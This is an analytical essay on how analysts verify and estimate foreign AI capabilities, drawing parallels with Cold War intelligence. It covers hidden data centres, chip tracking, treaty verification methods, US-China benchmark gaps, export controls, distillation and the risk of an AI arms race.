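Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres, divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

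Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), based on the data sheet for a complete Nvidia server, which comes to 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself draws 0.7 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*. Epoch AI assumes that a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which gives a total of 140 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which gives 100 MW.

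Estimating the number of chips from the power supply is harder, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kilowatts each. With today's mix of chips, 130 MW would support about 110,000 H100-equivalents, and with the 2028 mix about 300,000. An analyst who can measure a site's power but doesn't know which chips are inside could be wrong by a factor of almost three. The site may also have more power than it is using, so power capacity, like the floor space of a bomber factory, gives only an upper limit.

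A large data centre is still easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, and often gets a precise address from a building permit. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Large sites open in stages over months or years, so outsiders can get some warning, as they did with Soviet launch complexes. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as admitting that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it.

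### The missing million

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* to estimate how many chips could be in secret data centres. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

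The figure of a million is a judgment and could easily be too low or too high. The same paper elsewhere gives a range of "hundreds of thousands to millions" for chips with no known owner. A million is also a very loose limit for one site. That many H100s in one place would need about 1,300 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be very hard to hide. The same chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. The realistic limit on one hidden cluster therefore depends more on how large a building can be before someone notices it than on the number of missing chips.

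Analysts can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips the biggest buyers own from Nvidia's revenue disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending figures, without counting any hardware. The data centres it has identified hold about 15 percent of the world total, or 3 million chips. So more than 12 million chips in its data have a known owner but no known location, although Epoch AI has looked only for large sites.

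Chips also move after their first sale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI lists smuggled chips separately from China's official purchases, but its world total starts from the makers' sales, so it presumably already counts those chips under another owner. Some chips that look accounted for may therefore have gone elsewhere.

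The limit of a million also assumes that somebody monitors all the chips with known owners. No agreement requires that today, and a government could run a secret project on chips that appear openly in a company's accounts. Owners also rent out their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, so Epoch AI has begun to estimate use separately for five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

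### Smaller clusters are harder to find

The best outward sign of a data centre is its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. That would look odd, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

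Whether a small cluster matters depends on what the rules prohibit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long each cluster would take to reach these limits if an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 percent of that in practice.

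| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | Very large cooling plant and substation | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1–0.14 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 790 years |

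A cluster of 1,000 chips isn't worth looking for under the looser limit, but it could break the stricter one in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and they warn that their detection limit comes from this one open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

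The number of places to search also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves.

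Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so a very large run may no longer require a very large building. Google did this with its Gemini models for ordinary commercial reasons. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 chips split between 20 sites, each of which would need about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes use. They think a state could easily afford this if it made the run 30 percent more expensive.

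All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem, even though the buildings they look for are much more distinctive. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that early international inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A failed search for small data centres would be even weaker evidence of their absence than empty satellite photographs were of the absence of Soviet missiles.

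### People, papers and ideas

The most important advances in AI may leave almost no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improved methods behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. On the assumptions in the table, eight H100s perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of this size.

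But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer needs a bigger cluster to find out which are useful. Outsiders are more likely to notice these larger experiments, though they still could not see which idea the developer was testing.

Tracking researchers may reveal more. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers, alongside grid data and information on chip smuggling. The Manhattan Project's London office kept similar lists of German physicists. Such lists can show that a group of specialists has changed employer, but not what they have achieved there. The lists will also become less useful if AI systems do more of the research, because a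 rival could then expand its research without hiring anyone.

AI companies' publications used to reveal a great deal about their models. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published how its models improved with scale. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that American companies return to that openness. CIA officers lost a similar source when Soviet censors kept useful information on atomic research out of published papers, but American AI companies can choose to publish again.

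A finished model's parameters, or weights, can be stored in a file. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single portable drive. Moving plutonium takes shielding, containers and guards, but someone could copy these weights without leaving any sign a satellite or radiation detector could pick up. Internal use is just as hard to see, because a data centre where an unreleased model is writing code for its own developer may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

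### What corresponds to a test?

Nuclear explosions can be detected from far away. A network of about 300 stations now monitors for them and samples the air for radioactive debris, as American planes did in 1949. Missile tests are nearly as easy to detect because the missile has to fly a long way. By contrast, an AI training run ends with a file on a disk, and the developer can test the model in the same building without anyone outside noticing.

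The nearest equivalent to deploying a weapon is releasing a model. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can set it any task and train it further to see what else it can learn. American analysts could never test a Soviet warhead in service this way, and had to judge the SS-9 from radar tracks and telemetry. An open-weight model is better evidence of what a rival knows how to build than almost anything the CIA had on Soviet missiles.

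A released model is evidence of a rival's minimum capability. The developer may have a better model it has not released, and testers may fail to bring out everything the released model can do. The release also does not show how many copies the developer is running or what it plans to do with them. If the developer sells access and keeps the weights, outsiders can test the model, but they cannot retrain it as they like or be sure it is the same model the developer uses internally.

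Tests of AI models also give less certain answers than some physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which the 1987 missile treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it didn't. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No method can yet identify a model's dangerous abilities from its weights in a way that all experts would accept. A test can show that a model can do something, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't.

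### From a chip count to a capability

Suppose an outsider has somehow counted a rival's chips exactly. The amount of calculation in a training run is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is each chip's peak speed, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice and t is the length of the run. The outsider knows N and r, but has to guess the rest.

In an invented example, a rival has 100,000 H100 chips and has had 90 days to train a model. If it used a quarter of the chips at 30 percent of their peak speed, the training run took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If it used all of them at 45 percent, the run took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, roughly six times as many.

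The outsider must then guess how good the rival's methods are. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. A developer a year ahead in methods can therefore get the same result as others with about a third of the computation. With that uncertainty added, the high estimate is 18 times the low one, even though the chip count was exact.

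Efficiency gains also make any fixed limit on training compute outdated. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed little more than 1,000 two years later. The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has never fallen nearly that fast. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if its developer lets it do more calculation while answering. He calls compute a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability, which seems right. A large new cluster gives outsiders a good reason to ask what a rival is doing.

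The rated speed of the chips is only a rough guide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that a simple count of operations is an incomplete measure, and Epoch AI says that Huawei's chips may not perform as rated.

If outsiders can test a released model and estimate how much compute went into it, they can work out roughly how efficient its developer's methods were at the time. Cold War analysts did something similar when they used the size of a missile's tank, seen at a parade, to calculate weight from telemetry. The AI estimate becomes less reliable with each month after the release.

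### Reassurance and secrets

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviets worried that the inspectors would also spy. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley uses the episode to argue that giving a rival enough access to reassure it also exposes secrets.

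Monitoring is hardest when permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment. An inspector can count missile silos without learning much else. But a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and an inspector who checks may learn a company's trade secrets. Data centres are somewhere in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve customers, train a commercial model and analyse intelligence.

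Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, and the resulting uncertainty leads its rival to demand more access. Better analysis tools can make this worse, because software that finds forbidden training runs in power records may also reveal how often a company runs experiments and when its chips break down. Opponents of an agreement can then use any remaining doubt to call it unverifiable.

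Baker is more hopeful and thinks that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problem in AI could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators solved. Nearly all governments agreed to disclose the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and the two superpowers even shared those of their nuclear weapon bases.

This argument is good for the locations of data centres but weaker for their contents. An inspector who gets access to a model's weights could leave with a working copy, which is not possible when inspecting a missile. Any check on what a data centre is doing has to keep the inspector away from the weights, or at least prevent copying.

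### Proposals for checking an agreement

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two, as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors must check that the computing a country declares is what it claims to be, and that there is no large undeclared computing elsewhere. The authors describe six methods, each of which could in principle do the whole job if fully developed:

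| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | A rival may not trust the chip's maker |
| Devices on the cables between chips | The device compares the data traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | It needs separate computers that both sides trust |
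| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each side uses spies, intercepts and other sources | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

In the third method, a developer declares all the work its chips have done, and inspectors choose parts of it at random. They rerun those parts in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Then they add up the chip-hours they have confirmed and compare the total with the number available from the developer's chips.

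A site running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations on the earlier assumptions. That is below a limit of 10²⁴, but two such months together would exceed it. Inspectors would have to keep the unconfirmed share very small or track its total over time.

Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. To let an inspector test a model, they propose protected areas inside chips that run only code that both sides have approved. The inspector would see the test results but not the model's weights. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

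Scher and Thiergart also advise inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the important chips, while most data centres have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors could begin counting chips at declared sites almost at once if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart expect most of the more technical methods to take years to develop. Starting with new chips would also not account for the million or so that may already be missing.

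Restrictions on research need other tools because small experiments use few chips. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would not see the rest. Both sides would have to trust that system, and the company must not be able to fool it. An agreement might also let international inspectors visit any site at short notice. The treaty that bans chemical weapons already allows such visits, but no government has ever requested one.

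Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check exactly what information inspectors collect and keep. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a government that is trying to learn more. He therefore proposes that companies, governments and independent scientists test the methods together before anyone negotiates a treaty, to find out what the methods detect and what information they leak. Scientists from several countries did this for nuclear test detection, but it took two decades.

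## Do judgments of foreign AI repeat Cold War errors of analysis?

No agreement lets American inspectors into Chinese data centres, so US officials judge Chinese AI mainly from the models that Chinese companies release. Those models are better evidence than the Air Force had in 1955, when it forecast 247 Soviet bombers and inferred 230 of them from assumptions about Soviet factories and plans. People are more likely to repeat the Cold War errors when they explain why a Chinese model is good, forecast the next one or say what China wants to use its models for.

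### Who makes the judgment

In August 2026 Jay Clayton, a lawyer who once headed the financial markets regulator, became Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees all the American intelligence agencies. In October President Trump also gave him a new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the United States in the lead and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The official responsible for estimates of Chinese AI therefore also coordinates the effort to stay ahead of it, a position similar to the Air Force's when it estimated Soviet bombers.

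CIA deputy director Michael Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that the units studying advanced AI include the agency's Directorate of Science and Technology, which Wheelon once ran. He conceded that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example, because its R1 model of January 2025 reportedly surprised senior officials of two administrations. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, points out that Chinese media had been profiling the company since 2023. It also argues that most collection and analysis still went to traditional threats, and that analysts had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before they could talk to American AI companies.

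The most detailed public judgments of foreign AI come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is in the Commerce Department, outside the intelligence agencies. According to NIST, CAISI's parent body, the White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test leading Chinese models and to assess how widely people use foreign AI and the state of the international competition.

The intelligence agencies give their public view in their annual threat assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the March 2026 edition as calling China "the most capable competitor" in AI. The assessment says China is driving adoption at scale with its talent pool, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. It also says Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's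 *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

### Two months or eight?

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI calculates this lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests, and NDTV reports AISI's latest comparison. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, also gives a lag. Stanford University's AI Index, reported in Business Today (2026), compares scores directly.

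| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | The same | 2 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI | All open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
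| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | The best Chinese and American models | 6½ months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | The top American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |

CAISI (2026) treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek would fail half the time.

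DeepSeek's results put its V4 Pro model level with American ones that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro slightly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60, and on a reasoning test that few outsiders had seen, it scored 46 percent to Opus's 63. A developer can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so the private ones are better evidence. CAISI has an interest in the answer, because part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. The British study, however, lists V4 Pro among the models only four to seven months behind.

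Any single estimate of the lag is also less exact than it looks. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 that April, which suggests a lag of seven and a half months. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. American models had reached 141.0 by January 2025, which would make the lag at least ten months, and xAI's Grok 4 passed 147.2 in July, which would make it less than five.

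Scores also rise in jumps as new models come out, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose that American models score 75 in October and 85 in February, and a Chinese model scores 80 in June. The Chinese model is four months behind the American model that scored just above it and eight months behind the one that scored just below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those, which here would give a lag of about six months.

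The sharpest disagreement seems to be over Stanford's claim that the gap has "effectively closed". Its report says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American. Part of the conflict comes from the units, because a gap that is small as a percentage can still be a long lag in time. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trail closed ones by about 8 points. That is only about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150, but it is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart.

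The sources also differ on whether the gap is narrowing. The British figures show Chinese models catching up, but *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's measure of the gap between open and closed models had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. The two comparisons overlap, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they don't cover the same set of models.

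Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much a comparison between models depends on the choice of task. It beat the leading American models in a front-end coding ranking, which Axios reported under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint test of its hacking skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. On 41 flaws in browser software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These results were preliminary and came from very few tests. Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world to ninth on one index by September.

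All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, warns that the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". The difference depends on how long each side holds its models back. If American companies wait four months before release and Chinese companies wait one, a seven-month gap between released models means a ten-month gap between internal ones (7 + 4 − 1). American officials can ask their own companies how long they wait, but they have no easy way to learn how long Chinese companies do.

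### Chips in place of uranium

CIA analysts expected a late Soviet bomb partly because they thought uranium was scarce. Washington now relies on a shortage of chips, and has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage equals about two and a half years of progress (3^2.5 is about 16). Even half that advantage would equal almost two years, but China's measured lag is well under one year.

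National totals of computing power are a crude guide, since much American computing serves customers and several companies share the rest. But an analyst who forecast China's lag from chips alone would have underestimated the country, as CIA analysts underestimated the Soviet Union. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead at two to three months and describes export controls as having "diminishing effectiveness".

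Later evidence suggests that the chip shortage is nonetheless a serious constraint. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a new American rule that requires licences above about 750 H100s at data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips there without importing them. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than five months to do the amount of computation that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's leading model of late 2025.

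Moonshot rents most of its computing abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of that access could stretch the time between major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. The source was unnamed and made this forecast when the rule was a week old. Moonshot was already looking for computing in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, had just released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs like models of two to three trillion. If that is true, Z.AI has found a way to do more with the same chips.

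The chip shortage is better established than the uranium shortage was, but it is still a bad basis for predicting a date. Soviet miners had ore that American geologists did not know about. Some of the Chinese companies' extra chips, however, were in countries friendly to the United States. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that allowing this was a deliberate trade-off, because it might have let Washington examine data going in and out. If the new rule pushes Chinese training back to China, American analysts may see less of it.

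### From espionage to distillation

In 1949 the CIA's analysts gave Soviet spies no credit for the bomb. Today's officials do pay attention to copying. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", meaning that they had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said many AI companies use the technique. Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns.

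The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, shows how the technique works. In 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then further trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples. Once they had an answer, they could reuse it as often as they liked.

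Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, makes a rival's progress harder to estimate. A distilled model's test score reflects partly its developer's ability and partly the model it learned from. Chip counts become a worse guide because an American company has already done some of the computation. Forecasts also become less reliable. If China's lag is short because of Chinese engineering, it will probably stay short, but if it depends on access to American models, it could grow quickly once that access ends.

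The evidence does not yet show how much distillation explains the narrower gap between US and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's count of 200 million exchanges measures attempts, not what the developers gained. The Chinese documents mostly concern smaller models, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own design changes.

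Some evidence suggests that distillation matters to the leading companies as well. According to Reuters' sources, American safeguards against it have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. But the new chip rule arrived while those safeguards were tightening, so if Chinese releases slip in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused the delay.

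The more likely mistake now is to overestimate the role of copying. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complains that officials recast Moonshot's technical achievement as theft. Spies did help the Soviet nuclear program, but Burr thinks they saved it only a year or two, and Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors. An official who attributes Chinese progress to distillation alone will expect that progress to stop if distillation stops.

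### Ambitions and achievements

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, thinks Americans misread signs of Chinese strength by "mistaking ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities". The Air Force made the second mistake when it turned factory space into bombers. Qian takes several popular arguments in turn, including these about what goes into AI:

- **Talent.** China trains many researchers and some famous ones have gone home. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies also pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
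- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Spare power helps to run less efficient chips and does not replace the advanced ones that China lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up about 1.1 percent of web content, and the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting theirs, so both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also comes increasingly from later stages of training, which need specialised data that surveillance and ordinary web traffic do not supply.

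Her case on electricity is strong because a surplus of one input does not help when another is missing, which is also why floor space was a poor guide to bomber production. The talent figure is weaker than it looks because it counts people who had already moved to the United States by 2019 and leaves out younger researchers who never left China. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more and more of them are staying there.

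The 2026 threat assessment names two of the same resources, talent and data, but it does so to explain how China spreads the use of AI. They are more relevant to that than to building frontier models. The assessment also carefully describes leadership by 2030 as Beijing's goal, but a reader could easily mistake the goal for a forecast.

Published measurements of foreign AI mostly avoid the error of judging capability from plans and industrial capacity. CAISI and Epoch AI score finished models, so a Chinese plan or a new power station does not change their results. Cold War estimators could not check their estimates of the Soviet ICBM force in a similar way until 1961, when they could count launch sites.

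### A race to the same goal?

Because American leaders wanted a large bomber force, American intelligence analysts in the 1950s assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Critics say that Washington now sees American companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as humans at all kinds of mental work, and assumes that China is doing the same. A witness from Brookings (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they wanted to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, which was the purpose of national programmes such as "AI Plus".

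However, the Washington Times reported in 2025 that Chinese government and industry were pursuing both AGI and more unusual routes to advanced AI, including brain-computer links. Chinese profiles of DeepSeek had also described its pursuit of AGI. These reports conflict less with Chinese policy documents if officials and companies want different things. The documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants from factories and hospitals, but much poorer evidence of what DeepSeek's researchers are working on. Critics who infer from them that China has no interest in AGI are also relying on announced plans, even if their conclusion is more reassuring.

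In October 2026 *Foreign Policy* took the argument further, according to a Russian-language account by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. In this version, American estimators of the 1950s counted Soviet missiles wrongly, and Washington is now making a more basic mistake by measuring the wrong thing. It follows the technical performance of models, while Beijing judges success by how widely people use AI at home and abroad. (The account says the Air Force expected 500 Soviet missiles by 1960. The November 1957 estimate gave the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme.)

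The article's evidence is uneven. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined, but industrial robots do not necessarily use advanced AI. The AI Plus plan sets a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but according to the article itself, it is unclear what this percentage measures. Counting such targets as signs of success would be the error Qian describes.

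The better evidence concerns open-weight models. Developers downloaded Z.AI's GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times from one website within weeks of its release in August and produced about 80 modified versions. Within days, someone had posted a copy without its safety restrictions. No company can recall a model once it has spread like this, and a model's lag in months does not measure how widely it has spread.

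Whether Washington is measuring the wrong thing depends on what it wants to know. To judge how useful a Chinese model would be to hackers, officials need capability tests like the ones CAISI and AISI ran on Kimi K3. The simulated network in those tests had no active defenders, however, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended one. To judge whose technology other countries will depend on, officials need figures on use, which conflict at least as much as the test scores do. In mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But 80,000 Hours reports that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has monthly users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and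 Anthropic.

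## Could estimates of foreign AI feed a race?

If American officials believe that China is close behind in AI, they may drop safety rules or buy more military AI, and companies may spend less time testing their models. Some writers see a new missile gap in this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used that episode to warn against claims of new arms races, and *Foreign Policy* applied it to Chinese AI in October 2026. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, challenges the idea of an AI arms race in CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

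The comparison with the missile gap is inexact because Americans in 1960 feared a Soviet lead that did not exist, while nearly every test of AI models finds an American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates this narrow lead at six to seven months.

The missile gap is more useful as a warning about misjudging what China wants. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden came to fear that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. But the Chinese government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" in its latest five-year plan. It has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, although a state programme to build AGI would probably require this.

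### Who gains from a high estimate?

In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had also warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. If he meant all spending, his claim is hard to reconcile with the 16-fold American advantage in computing power. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period.

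The Pentagon had its own reason to welcome such warnings. Its budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. A national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called for a fivefold rise. But in an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, her guest disputes that there is an arms race in spending, because AI takes up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget.

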